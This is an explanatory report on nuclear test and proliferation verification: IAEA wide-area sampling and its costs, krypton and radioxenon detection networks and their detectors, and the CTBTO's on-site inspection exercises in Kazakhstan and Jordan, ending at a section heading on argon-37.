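Article 9 of the Model Additional Protocol requires a state to give access for wide-area sampling, but only under certain conditions. *Wide Area Environmental Sampling in Iran* (Dillon, 2006) quotes them in full: the Board must first approve both the use of the method and its procedures, and the IAEA must then consult the state. Governments could therefore accept wide-area sampling in principle in 1997 without deciding whether it would work or who would pay for it.

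They had little evidence on which to base a decision. *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities*, a paper from 1994, reported that the IAEA had largely not examined long-range monitoring, apart from water sampling in Iraq. The IAEA and six member states therefore carried out a three-year study, completed in 1999. They imagined a hidden plant that produced either 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. They estimated how much material the plant would release and how far that material could travel and still be detectable in a laboratory, generally assuming that no known nuclear facility operated nearby.

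The participants concluded that air samples offered the best chance of detection per sample. They warned that a network could be expensive even under the best conditions, with the cost depending heavily on the type of plant, the size of the region and the error rates that governments would accept. Their estimates relied on uncertain figures for how much a secret plant would release and how much the natural and industrial background varied. They recommended a small field trial to check these figures before anyone built a network. Kuhn and colleagues reported that air sampling trials were due to start in Britain in July 2001, possibly followed by others in Russia. An initial trial took place at a reprocessing site, but its analysis was not complete when they wrote.

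#### Why the cost rises so fast

Dillon, a consultant who had worked for the IAEA, later made his own rough estimate for Iran. He assumed a square grid of air samplers in which the diagonal of each square equals the detection range, *R*. Each square then has sides of *R*/√2 and an area of *R*²/2. With extra stations along the border, the number required is

stations = 2 × area / *R*² + √2 × border length / *R*

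Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres and has a land border of 5,400 kilometres. With a range of 100 kilometres, the formula gives 406 stations, which Dillon rounded to 400. With a range of 10 kilometres, it gives 33,764.

Changing the filters every two weeks at 400 stations would produce 10,400 samples a year. The IAEA was then collecting several hundred swipes a year worldwide. Dillon put the yearly cost at $16.7 million, including $10.4 million for analysis at $1,000 per sample. Adding water, plant and swipe samples could bring the total close to $30 million, about a quarter of the safeguards department's yearly budget at the time. At the shorter range, analyzing the air samples alone would cost almost $880 million a year at the same price per sample.

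These figures show how the cost grows, but not what a working network would need. Dillon stressed that he had not shown that 400 stations could detect anything useful, and Iran's mountains would make an evenly spaced grid a poor choice. He still thought the expense reasonable compared with the cost of a war or a nuclear attack. That argument supports paying for a method that works, but the studies had not yet shown that wide-area sampling would.

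Several researchers tried to reduce the cost by searching fewer places. Swindle, Pearson and colleagues (2001), in *Screening of potential sites for undeclared nuclear facilities in environmental monitoring*, warned of "exorbitant costs" over large areas and proposed screening out unsuitable land first. Dillon suggested looking for places with power, water, transport and suitable rock, which he guessed would cover less than 10 per cent of Iran. However, a state that knew how the IAEA chose its areas could build somewhere else. Inspectors could also save money by combining samples from neighbouring stations and testing them separately only if the mixture looked suspicious.

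#### Krypton and the problem of background

Krypton-85 is the most promising signal of secret reprocessing. This radioactive gas forms in reactor fuel and escapes when workers dissolve the fuel. The gas is hard to trap because it hardly reacts with anything. Enriching fresh uranium releases none, so krypton monitoring would not find a secret enrichment plant.

Measurements near the German reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe between 1985 and 1988 show how quickly the signal fades with distance. When the plant was separating 4 kilograms of plutonium a week, weekly air samples had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of revealing this from less than a kilometre away. The chance fell to 40 per cent at 39 kilometres and 15 per cent at 130.

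Decades of legal reprocessing have also left krypton all over the world. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, simulated emissions from the ten reprocessing plants active in 2010. On about 40 per cent of the Earth's land, recent releases from these plants made krypton levels vary by more than 10 per cent above the baseline. The researchers also simulated secret plants. Emissions from nearby legal plants masked those from a secret plant in central France, and strong winds dispersed most of the signal from another in the American Great Plains.

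A plant in South America was easier to find because the background there is low. It raised krypton levels noticeably over an area *a* of 175,000 square kilometres, out of the world's total land area *A* of 149 million. If inspectors take *n* air samples at random places, the chance that at least one falls in the affected area is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *a*/*A*)ⁿ

With 100 samples the chance of detection is 11.1 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 69.1 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 2,550 samples. The formula treats every sample from the affected area as a detection and does not count false alarms. The researchers also describe a threshold that 84 per cent of ordinary samples would fall below. If inspectors investigated every sample above it, 1,000 samples would produce about 160 false alarms.

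A later estimate of the number of samples needed is much lower, mainly because it covers a smaller area. In a report for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, summarised by IPFM (2018), Schoeppner found that about 50 random samples might detect significant secret reprocessing across 10 million square kilometres, an area about the size of China. That is five samples per million square kilometres, close to the 6.7 in the earlier worldwide example with 1,000 samples. If a secret plant affected the same 175,000 square kilometres, the formula gives 50 samples a 59 per cent chance of finding it.

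Monitoring a known site is far easier. IPFM reported that two or three stations downwind would be enough to confirm that reprocessing had stopped at Dimona in Israel or Yongbyon in North Korea. For unknown sites, the 2016 paper *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* judged a fixed network too costly and preferred mobile sampling. Even with mobile sampling, only plants separating at least a bomb's worth of plutonium each week had a realistic chance of being found, whereas the hidden plant in the IAEA's 1990s study made that much in a year.

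Governments could make the method more sensitive by having legal reprocessing plants report their krypton releases every day, so that analysts could subtract them, or install equipment to capture the gas. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker note that capture technology exists but is expensive. Countries with large legal reprocessing industries would pay most of that cost, although the benefit would be in detecting illegal reprocessing elsewhere.

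### Still awaiting approval

Specialists most often blame cost for the lack of progress. *The Case for the Application of Worldwide Marine Radioactivity Studies*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper from around 2013, called wide-area sampling the most effective deterrent against secret plants but "currently cost-prohibitive". *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a 2016 review, listed technical limits, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals as further obstacles, and found that nobody had deployed a robust system. The IAEA also had cheaper ways to look for secret work, because it could study satellite images and information from member states, then use the Additional Protocol to take swipes at a particular place. Each success with this targeted approach weakened the case for paying to sample a whole country.

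In 2026 the Board still appears not to have approved wide-area sampling. An American law passed in 2006, and still in force in April 2026, requires the President to notify Congress within 30 days if the Board does so. It appears in the U.S. Code as *Notification to Congress of IAEA Board Approval of Wide-area Environmental Sampling*. A neighbouring provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 22* forbids the IAEA to do such sampling at a specified location in the United States, with limited exceptions that the government must first justify. Board approval would therefore not guarantee inspectors access everywhere in the United States, even though the country has helped to pay for much of the research.

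## Since 1999: The test-ban organisation's radioactive xenon detectors

The IAEA's member states have never approved wide-area sampling, but in 1996 the test-ban treaty called for a worldwide network of air samplers before all the equipment existed. The network has 80 stations that collect radioactive dust, and 40 of them must also measure radioactive xenon, a gas. In 1996 seismic monitoring was already well developed, but the only instruments for measuring xenon were laboratory ones that specialists operated by hand. In 1999 the member states of the test-ban organisation (CTBTO) asked its Secretariat to test automatic instruments, and this work became the International Noble Gas Experiment.

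### Why xenon

A nuclear explosion produces a lot of xenon, which hardly reacts with anything and so has a better chance than other debris of escaping through cracks in the rock after an underground test. *Ten Years of Development of Equipment for Measurement of Atmospheric Radioactive Xenon* (Auer, Kumberg and colleagues, 2010) explains why krypton-85, the best signal of secret reprocessing, is a poor signal of explosions. An explosion yields only about a twentieth as much krypton-85 as xenon-133, the main xenon isotope. Air in the northern hemisphere also already contains about 1.5 becquerels of krypton-85 per cubic metre (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), while the usual level of xenon-133 in Europe, Japan and the United States is about a thousandth of a becquerel (1 millibecquerel) per cubic metre.

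The stations measure four kinds of xenon, with half-lives of 9.1 hours (xenon-135), 2.2 days (xenon-133m), 5.2 days (xenon-133) and 11.8 days (xenon-131m). (The "m" marks a nucleus that still holds extra energy.) Their proportions give a clue to whether the xenon came from a reactor or an explosion. In a reactor that runs for months, xenon-135 decays almost as fast as it forms, while the longer-lived kinds build up. An explosion produces its xenon almost at once, so the short-lived kinds make up a much larger share at first. The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 may be 10,000 times higher after an underground explosion than in a release from a reactor, according to *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes by Absorption*.

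This difference fades quickly. Suppose an explosion made equal numbers of xenon-135 and xenon-133 atoms, and no more formed afterwards. The xenon-135 would at first be about 14 times as radioactive, because its half-life is 14 times shorter. That ratio would halve about every ten hours. After four days it would be 0.016, which is within the range of 0.007 to 0.069 measured from ordinary civil releases at Schauinsland, a German mountain station.

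Medical isotope plants cause more confusion than reactors. They irradiate their targets for only a few days and then dissolve them. According to *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon*, gas they release promptly can have isotope ratios like those of an explosion. Some plants have released 10¹⁵ becquerels within hours. Auer and colleagues estimate that a 1-kiloton underground explosion might release about 10¹⁴ becquerels of xenon-133, a tenth as much. Analysts therefore try to detect at least three of the four isotopes, compare the result with the station's past readings and use weather data to trace the air back to its source. An international project has also put monitors in the chimneys of cooperating plants, so analysts can see when they release xenon.

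### What the treaty required

The network's designers aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days. The CTBTO's member states turned this goal into minimum requirements for xenon systems. Each system must be able to detect 1 millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air, collect each sample within 24 hours and report the result within 48 hours of starting collection. It must also deliver at least 95 per cent of its data and be out of action for at most 15 days a year.

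The sensitivity figure follows from the distance between stations, typically about 1,000 kilometres. Over that distance, the air dilutes a release by a factor of between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸, so a release of 10¹⁴ becquerels would arrive at a concentration of between 0.1 and 1,000 millibecquerels per cubic metre. Auer and colleagues conclude that a system that meets the requirement would probably detect the explosion. By their figures, though, it would miss the weakest signals in that range, which is a good reason to want detectors more sensitive than the minimum.

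The smallest permitted sample is the xenon from 10 cubic metres of air, which at 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre would produce one decay every 100 seconds. An instrument has to count for hours to distinguish these decays from other radiation.

### Four national prototypes

Laboratories in four countries offered to build automatic systems:

- **ARSA**, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States
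- **SAUNA**, from Sweden's defence research agency, FOI
- **SPALAX**, from France's atomic energy commission, the CEA
- **ARIX**, from the Khlopin Radium Institute in Russia

Governments paid for most of this early work. PNNL developed its prototype over three years with support from the US Department of Energy, and the other three developers were also state institutions. Under the treaty, the CTBTO pays to build and run the stations unless the host country chooses to pay.

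All four systems pass air over activated charcoal, which holds xenon more strongly than it holds the main gases in air. Heating the charcoal to about 250–300°C releases the xenon. The system then removes water, carbon dioxide and radon, a natural radioactive gas that would otherwise swamp the signal. Finally, it measures the sample's radioactivity, *A*, and the volume of ordinary, stable xenon, *V*, in cubic centimetres. Each cubic metre of air contains 0.087 cubic centimetres of xenon, so the concentration is

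*C* = 0.087 × *A* / *V*

An error in *V* therefore affects the result as much as an error in *A*.

The designs differed mainly in how they measured radioactivity. SPALAX used a very precise gamma-ray detector, which was good at finding xenon-133 but much less sensitive to xenon-131m. The others counted only gamma rays or X-rays that arrived at the same moment as an electron, which excluded most background radiation. But xenon soaked into the plastic of their detectors, and about 5 per cent of a strong sample could show up in the next measurement. Operators corrected for this by measuring the empty detector before each sample.

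### The comparison at Freiburg

The first of the four systems, ARSA, reached the German Federal Office for Radiation Protection in Freiburg in October 1999. All four eventually ran there side by side, and the comparison ended in February 2001. The testers measured the city's air and injected known mixtures of radioactive xenon into the air intakes or directly into the detectors. They also re-analysed some stored samples in the office's laboratory.

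The systems agreed well with one another and with the laboratory. Their accuracy approached 10–20 per cent, and all four met the sensitivity requirement, with detection limits between 0.1 and 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre. Several of the people who reported these results worked for the office that hosted the test, and another worked for the CTBTO's Secretariat, but the injected samples were a partly independent check.

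The testers also found a possible cause of false alarms. In Freiburg's air they measured a ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 of nearly 10, and the evidence pointed to a reactor starting up. Specialists had long assumed that only an explosion could produce a high ratio. The problem showed up because Freiburg has many nuclear facilities around it. A trial in clean air would have been easier to interpret but might have missed it.

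### Operation at the stations

During the field phase, control passed in steps from developers to users. Developers first had unrestricted access to tune their systems at the stations. Station operators and the Secretariat then ran each type for at least six months. If a type succeeded, the Secretariat installed more units and worked on maintenance, manuals and the rules for certification, the formal finding that a station meets its technical and operating requirements.

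Companies took over production of SAUNA and SPALAX, while the Khlopin institute continued to supply ARIX. The American system was not sold commercially, but SAUNA and later versions of ARIX used its method of measuring both electrons and gamma rays. Auer and colleagues compared the three types in the field with the minimum requirements:

| | Requirement | SPALAX | SAUNA | ARIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
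| Air in each sample | At least 10 m³ | 50–75 m³ | 25–30 m³ | 36 m³ |
| Collection time | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Time before reporting | Up to 48 hours | Up to 48 hours | 30 hours | 34 hours |
| Detection limit for xenon-133 | 1 mBq/m³ | 0.2–0.6 mBq/m³ | 0.2–0.4 mBq/m³ | 0.2–0.3 mBq/m³ |

The systems performed much worse on reliability than on sensitivity. Between July 2004 and July 2008 they were out of action 25.9 per cent of the time, or about 95 days a year, when only 15 were permitted. Detector cooling, gas processing and software caused most of the problems. Operators could fix many software and gas-processing faults within days if they had spare parts, but detector failures lasted weeks or months. These figures partly reflect the network's lack of a working maintenance system at the time.

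The SPALAX installed at Schauinsland in February 2004 produced good measurements but had long breakdowns. It detected xenon-133 in all but two of its 995 samples up to 2008, but a fault in its detector cooling stopped it from April 2006 to February 2007. The German office's older system had measured the same air since 1980, and its weekly results were on average 27 per cent lower than those from SPALAX. When the office re-analysed 37 stored SPALAX samples, its results were again lower, by 19 per cent. The likely cause was a difference in how the two systems measured the volume of stable xenon.

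Certification came almost ten years after installation, according to Analytik NEWS's *Monitoring the ban on nuclear tests* (2013). The laboratories that check the stations' samples took even longer to be certified. *Xenon Laboratory Intercomparison Exercises Performed in 2012* (2013) reported that, in three comparisons, results from two groups of laboratories differed by about 30 per cent, though results within each group agreed closely. Seibersdorf Laboratories in Austria became the first laboratory certified for xenon in December 2014. By the end of 2025, only five of the network's 16 laboratories had this certification.

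### North Korea's tests

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, when few xenon systems were running. The operating records for 2004 to 2008 add up to fewer than seven systems running continuously. Seismometers detected the explosion, but one that small could in principle have been chemical. Researchers then found radioactive xenon in South Korea and at Yellowknife in northern Canada. Auer and colleagues called these detections the most convincing evidence that the explosion was nuclear. The network deserves only part of the credit, because *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection* attributes one of the detections to a Swedish system similar to those at the stations.

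The second test, on 25 May 2009, was larger. The network had also grown, with 16 systems sending data by October 2008 and six more being installed. Seismic stations recorded the explosion, but nobody appears to have reported radioactive xenon from it. The rock may have held the gas in, or too little may have reached a station before it decayed. Even better detectors cannot detect gas that stays underground, so the absence of xenon was not evidence that the explosion was chemical.

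After the third test, on 12 February 2013, the detectors took about eight weeks to pick up xenon. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* used 57 measurements of xenon-133, taken at four stations between 5 and 15 April, to work out where the gas had come from. Measurements showing no xenon also ruled out some possible sources. By 5 April only about a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remained, and the two shorter-lived isotopes had practically disappeared. Analysts therefore had less isotopic evidence to distinguish the test from civil releases, and relied heavily on weather models and on already knowing when and where the explosion had happened.

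Xenon thus helped to confirm two of the three tests, but in 2013 it did so long after the 14-day design target. Three tests at one site are too few to measure the network's chance of detecting a test, especially as the amount of gas that escaped probably varied greatly.

### Replacing the detectors

By late 2018 the network had 31 xenon systems, 25 of them certified, and developers in the same four countries were offering replacements. The new models were SAUNA III, SPALAX NG, Russia's MIKS and Xenon International, designed by PNNL and made by the American company Teledyne Brown Engineering. *Next Generation Noble Gas Systems Acceptance Process* (Plenteda and Kalinowski, 2018) sets out the requirements for each. After basic tests, a new system must deliver 95 per cent of its data over a year in typical station conditions. Its developer must also provide manuals, a list of spare parts with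 their costs, and a plan for keeping the design in production.

For the first part of the year, usually six months, the system runs at its developer's site and sends data continuously to Vienna. It then runs beside an older system, which keeps supplying the official data while analysts compare the two. The plan for SAUNA III, for example, was to put it next to a SAUNA II at an American station. Without this overlap, analysts could mistake a difference like the one at Schauinsland for a sudden change in the atmosphere, and they could no longer rely on the station's past readings to judge a new one.

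New detectors also change the data, so both the organisation's data centre and national data centres have to adapt. Plenteda, Gheddou and Hermanspahn (2020), in *Next Generation Noble Gas Systems Acceptance At The CTBTO*, reported that the organisation's centre had started a software project to process the new systems' results. The Secretariat also keeps a SPALAX at its Vienna headquarters to test parts that could improve existing stations without replacing everything. Plenteda, Gohla and colleagues, in *Next Generation Noble Gas Systems for the IMS Network*, reported that new membranes and a stronger compressor let this SPALAX collect about as much xenon in 12 hours as the certified French systems did in a full cycle.

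Xenon International collects a sample every six hours and can detect 0.15 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre. Its first acceptance test began in April 2020. PNNL reported that it worked 97.8 per cent of the time, and by June 2023 the Secretariat had accepted it, according to *International Acceptance Testing* (2023). It reached a station almost two years later. General Dynamics Mission Systems, an American contractor, bought the first commercial unit in January 2023, received it in May 2024 and spent about a year preparing for deployment with the CTBTO.

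When the team injected known xenon into the air intake that year, the system's own software and the analysis program for national data centres gave different results for xenon-133m. O'Mara, Davies and colleagues, in *Initial Operational and Processing Experience for Data from the First Commercial Unit*, traced the fault to the way the program adjusted the detector's energy scale. The CTBTO's own software behaved similarly and needed the same correction. After a year of measurements, the two analyses of xenon-133 differed by an average of 1.3 per cent, though both could share an error in the underlying measurements. The first unit in the network went to station RN75, in the United States, in March 2025.

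SAUNA III collects xenon from 40 cubic metres of air every six hours (Aldener, Axelsson and colleagues, *SAUNA III*, 2023), or 160 cubic metres a day, which is 16 times the minimum. Four or five of the systems were in the network by September 2025. They still needed fixes after the acceptance process. *Lessons learned SAUNA III*, a poster by Karlsson from the manufacturer, lists worn pumps, corroded drains and software that crashed or lost data without an internet connection. The manufacturer has an interest in presenting these faults as solved, but according to the poster, it was still evaluating a new pump and a new supplier of water filters.

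CTBTO (2025) counted 32 installed systems in June 2025, 26 of them certified, and expected to focus on installing more over the next few years. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the same totals for the end of December, so the network had gained only one system in seven years. The organisation had installed five next-generation systems during 2025, but at least some of these must have replaced older ones. It had also revalidated one system (reviewed its certification after a major change). Eight of the 40 places were still empty. Filling some of them depends on host countries. The organisation was negotiating contracts for four of its 80 radionuclide stations and had not started work on three others. Older equipment across the monitoring network was reaching the end of its useful life, and member states had agreed a budget for 2026–2027 with no increase, even for inflation.

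## 2008 to 2026: Full-scale exercises for test-ban inspections

The CTBTO's seismometers and xenon detectors can show that an explosion probably took place and roughly where, but not always that it was nuclear. They apparently did not show this for North Korea's second test. The test-ban treaty therefore also provides for on-site inspections. No team has ever carried out a real one, so all the evidence of how well it would work comes from tests and exercises.

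### What inspectors would do

Any member of the treaty could request an inspection, using data from the monitoring network or its own national sources. An Executive Council of 51 member states would have 96 hours to decide, and 30 would have to agree (Mackby, 2015, *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*). The inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. Up to 40 inspectors could search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for up to 130 days, though the decisive evidence might lie within an area the size of a football pitch.

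CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)* explains that the inspectors would begin with the least intrusive methods and report to the Council within 25 days. The Council could then stop the search or let it continue with more intrusive methods. At the end the inspectors would report what they had found and how far the host had cooperated, leaving the member states to decide whether the host had broken the treaty.

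The treaty permits 17 techniques. Some help inspectors decide where to look. Inspectors can fly over the area, photograph it in visible and infrared light, and place seismometers to record aftershocks, the small tremors that follow as rock collapses into the cavity left by an explosion. Other techniques reveal what is underground. Inspectors can measure the slightly weaker gravity above a tunnel and the distortions that buried pipes and cables cause in the Earth's magnetic field. They can also send radar pulses, electric currents or seismic waves into the ground.

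Inspectors need radioactive traces to prove that an explosion was nuclear, since a quarry also has pipes, tunnels and blasting. They can measure gamma rays, analyse soil, plants and water, and test air drawn from the soil for radioactive xenon and argon-37. Argon-37 forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the rock. Inspectors may also drill for radioactive samples deep underground.

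The gases do not last long. If *T* is the half-life of a gas and *t* is the time since the explosion, then

share left = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days and argon-37 one of 35 days. Two weeks after an explosion, 16 per cent of the xenon-133 and 76 per cent of the argon-37 remain. After five weeks, 1 per cent of the xenon and 50 per cent of the argon are left. After 130 days the xenon has practically gone, but about 8 per cent of the argon is left. A team that arrives late or is delayed by its hosts therefore depends more on argon.

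No state can request an inspection before the treaty enters into force, because the Council that would have to approve it will not exist until then. In 2014, eight of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty first had not done so. By late 2025 there were nine, because Russia had withdrawn its ratification. The United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies, and the CTBTO cannot send inspectors to investigate.

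Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, discussed another gap with Kommersant (Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*). The monitoring network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, but the treaty also forbids smaller ones. Floyd presented inspections as one way to deal with these, but they could help only if another source, such as a satellite image, first showed inspectors where to search.

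### The 2008 exercise and its gaps

The CTBTO held its first full-scale exercise, called an integrated field exercise, in 2008 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where Soviet and American scientists had measured a nuclear test together 20 years earlier. By Mackby's count, the inspectors tried ten techniques. But a table in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik, who both work for the CTBTO, lists only four as fully used: finding their position, observing by eye, taking photographs and recording aftershocks. The inspectors used five others to a limited extent and saw a demonstration of argon measurement.

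The most serious gap was that nobody measured xenon, so the exercise left out most of the evidence that distinguishes a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Member states contributed gamma-ray equipment that did not meet the specifications set by their own technical working group. Inspectors also lacked a developed method for observing from the ground. The United States stayed away, as it did from all on-site inspection work under President George W. Bush, so the exercise lacked some of the world's most experienced specialists.

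The organisation then settled into a cycle. Evaluators identify gaps, the Secretariat writes an action plan, and specialists test improvements separately before combining them in larger build-up exercises. A full exercise then tests whether the parts work together, and its evaluation leads to the next plan.

*CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball, 2014) describes work from 2009 onwards in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan. Specialists tested infrared sensors for aircraft and checked that an inspected state could not eavesdrop on the inspectors' communications. A smaller exercise in Jordan in 2010 focused on visual observation from the ground, one of the weak points in the Kazakhstan exercise. Three build-up exercises followed in the two years before the next full-scale exercise.

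The table gives Summers and Bramnik's assessment of nine of the 17 techniques.

| Technique | 2008, Kazakhstan | 2014, Jordan | Available for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock monitoring | Full use, 30 stations | Full use, 50 stations | Yes, and stations can transmit their data |
| Visual observation | Full use, but no developed method on the ground | Full use, with a better ground method | Yes |
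| Gamma-ray surveys | Limited | Full use, relying on member states | Yes |
| Xenon measurement | None | Full or partial, relying on member states | Yes |
| Argon-37 measurement | Demonstration only | Full or partial, relying on member states | Only in laboratories away from the site |
| Gravity mapping | None | Full use | Yes |
| Active seismic surveys | None | Partial | Yes, with a hired source of seismic waves |
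| Resonance seismometry | None | None | Partly, with no means of processing the data |
| Drilling | None | None | As a concept |

### Maridia and Alluvia

The second exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014 beside the Dead Sea in Jordan. Specialists from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States wrote the scenario, and some of them had worked on nuclear tests for many years. The group studied 150 possible locations before choosing where to put the evidence.

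In the scenario, the treaty had been in force for six months when, at 5.54 a.m. on 28 October, the monitoring network recorded a magnitude 4 event in a country called Maridia. The network then detected xenon-133. Maridia's neighbour Alluvia, whose own station had also detected the gas, requested an inspection. Maridia protested that it had always supported the treaty and denied the accusation, but the Council approved the request.

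The organisation now had six days to move 150 tonnes of equipment and about 200 people from Austria to Jordan. Staff checked 431 pieces of equipment, each with a bar code, and packed them into air-freight containers designed so that inspectors could use some of the equipment without unloading it. They met the deadline, but CTBTO's *High-level group observes IFE14's field activities* (2014) gives the preparation time as around four years, and Jordan had agreed long before to let everyone in. The deployment was good evidence that the packing system worked, but weaker evidence that the organisation could respond to an unexpected request.

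The inspectors set up base in a car park, with inflatable tents for offices, a decontamination tent and portable laboratories in cargo containers. Forty people played the inspectors and about 25 played Maridia's officials, fewer than a real government would send. The organisers also shortened the timetable, allowing 30 days for an inspection that could last 130, and ten days for the initial period instead of 25.

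### Narrowing the search

The first field teams went out two weeks after the imaginary explosion. One team photographed the whole area from helicopters with handheld cameras, while others put out seismometers and drove through the mountains looking for fresh landslides, scraped earth and roads that led nowhere. Mackby, who attended as a technical observer, reported 18 aftershock stations. Summers and Bramnik list 50, which may be the number the team had available.

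By 20 November the inspectors had carried out 137 field missions, including sampling and laboratory work, and marked 29 areas of interest, which they called polygons. They soon dropped most of the polygons in the south and concentrated on numbers 18 and 29.

Inspectors had to narrow the search before using the slower techniques. To map gravity in polygon 18, for example, a team marked out squares of four square metres with stakes, tape and orange paint. At one reading per square, an area the size of a football pitch would require almost 1,800 readings, and the full inspection area would require 250 million. If a violator makes the real site look unremarkable from the air, inspectors may rule it out before they use the instruments that could reveal it.

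The terrain also caused problems, rodents chewed through cables almost every day, and some data was lost as a result. Herders sometimes blocked the road with their animals, and private landowners had to agree before anyone could install equipment. The inspectors worked 12 to 14 hours a day but analysed only three to five samples in that time.

### Bargaining over access

Polygon 18 contained a short road ending at a locked grated door in a hillside, and the inspectors suspected a tunnel. With Maridia's permission, they drew air from behind the door through a tube. Above the door, an inspector was wiping a pipe to collect traces when its cap came off in his hand. Maridia's senior representative demanded an explanation and threatened to exclude the team from the site. The inspector explained that the hinge was already broken.

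The incident came at a bad time because the team wanted to bring in two geoprobes, large machines that make holes about five metres deep. Maridia replied that permission normally took three weeks, but after further talks the machines arrived within a few days. Polygon 29, an old quarry, was harder to enter. Maridia declared part of it a restricted site on security grounds, which the treaty allows for areas up to four square kilometres. From outside, the inspectors could see a pipe with wires coming out of it, cracked buildings and freshly ploughed ground. Satellite images showed that someone had recently improved the road.

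Unlike instrument tests, this part of the exercise made inspectors decide how hard to push, knowing that each delay of just over five days would halve the remaining xenon-133. The delay in Jordan was mild, however, and the people causing it also wanted the exercise to finish on time. A government hiding a nuclear test would have a strong reason to take the full three weeks, by which time only about 6 per cent of the xenon-133 would be left.

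### What they found, and who had put it there

The geoprobe eventually made holes in polygon 29, and inspectors drew air from them overnight into a large balloon. The portable laboratories found xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37 in samples from beneath the soil. Inspectors also found iodine-131, another product of nuclear explosions. The seismometers recorded four local events, including one explosion and at least one possible aftershock.

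Maridia offered other explanations for almost all the evidence. It said the original event was an earthquake, in a region where earthquakes are common. It attributed the xenon at the monitoring stations to a medical isotope plant, and the iodine to a spill during a groundwater study. The argon was also open to dispute because the quarry was limestone, and natural neutrons can produce argon-37 in calcium-rich rock. The xenon beneath the quarry was the hardest to explain away, since a distant isotope plant would not easily account for it. On 6 December the two sides signed a document recording the preliminary findings, with Maridia still denying a test. Experts present told Mackby privately that the evidence pointed to a nuclear explosion.

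The scenario writers had created that evidence by setting off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals and injecting radioactive gas into some of the samples before the laboratory analysed them. Labak, Sussman and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques*, add that the scenario writers also buried pipes and borehole casings at shallow depth and gave the inspectors a computer-modelled seismic event to investigate.

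The gas results therefore show that the laboratory could measure xenon and argon in a sample that contained them, but not that gas from a real explosion would have risen through the rock at that spot, or that inspectors would have put their tubes in the right place to catch it. The searches for buried objects were more realistic, because the pipes had actually been buried and the inspectors had not been told where.

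Only the people controlling the exercise knew the full scenario in advance, which made it a fairer test. But there was only one scenario, in which the accused state was guilty. One success cannot show how often inspectors would miss a violation, and an exercise without an innocent state cannot measure how often they would raise a false alarm. The organisers could test for false alarms by staging an inspection in which the suspicious event was an earthquake and the xenon came from a hospital supplier.

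A conference abstract, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), accepts that some artificiality in exercises is unavoidable. For instance, planners choose the location of an exercise, whereas in a real inspection the violator would have chosen it, perhaps for its difficult rock, bad roads or nearby mines.

### The cost of the Jordan exercise

Accounts of the cost differ by a factor of two. During the exercise, the CTBTO put the total at around $10 million, and Kimball reported an estimate of $10.3 million that included equipment and other help from nine states and the European Union. Mackby later wrote that the Secretariat had spent $10 million and that the European Union and ten countries had contributed another $10 million in cash and in kind. Her account is probably more complete because it came later and separates the two sources, but borrowed equipment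 is difficult to value, and the true total may be anywhere between the two figures.

Donors supplied some of the most important instruments. The European Union paid for a mobile xenon system and airborne infrared sensors. China paid for the argon system, then the only mobile one in the world. If either donor had declined, the inspectors might have had no gas evidence against Maridia.

### Early praise and the later review

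The CTBTO's leaders declared the exercise a success before anyone had evaluated it. On 18 November, when the inspectors had been in the field for about a week, Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the exercise helped prove the organisation was ready to detect any type of nuclear test. In CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), he said it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us".

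John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, was more careful in the same announcement. In a preliminary assessment, he called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and clearly better than the one in 2008 and the build-up exercises. The record supports his claim of improvement, but governments cannot infer from it how likely inspectors would be to catch a violator.

Zerbo and the organisation also hoped that a convincing demonstration would encourage more states to ratify the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States took part in the exercise. All five had signed the treaty without ratifying it, and none has ratified it since.

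Experts who spoke to Mackby were positive overall but listed several faults:

- Some inspectors missed obvious signs, and the team took too few samples.
- Finding the iodine in polygon 29 took longer than expected.
- The team underestimated travel times and did not study its data enough beforehand to rule out unsuitable places.
- A high-resolution camera failed on an early flight, some radiation detectors malfunctioned, and other breakdowns delayed later flights.

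The experts thought staff should have run the equipment more often while it was in storage in Vienna. Buying better instruments would not solve this upkeep problem.

The formal review was due in 2015, with workshops in Israel and Vienna. Participants and outside evaluators would contribute to a new action plan for member states by the end of that year. Later changes suggest some of the plan's priorities. In 2014 the organisation had relied on member states for xenon and gamma-ray equipment, but by 2025 it expected to have this equipment fully available for the next exercise. The aftershock stations could transmit their data, and an upgraded system for the first flight recorded sound, video and position together. The organisation still did not have every permitted technique. Drilling, which might provide the strongest evidence when no gas reaches the surface, was only a concept in 2025.

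### Argon-37, from demonstration to specification
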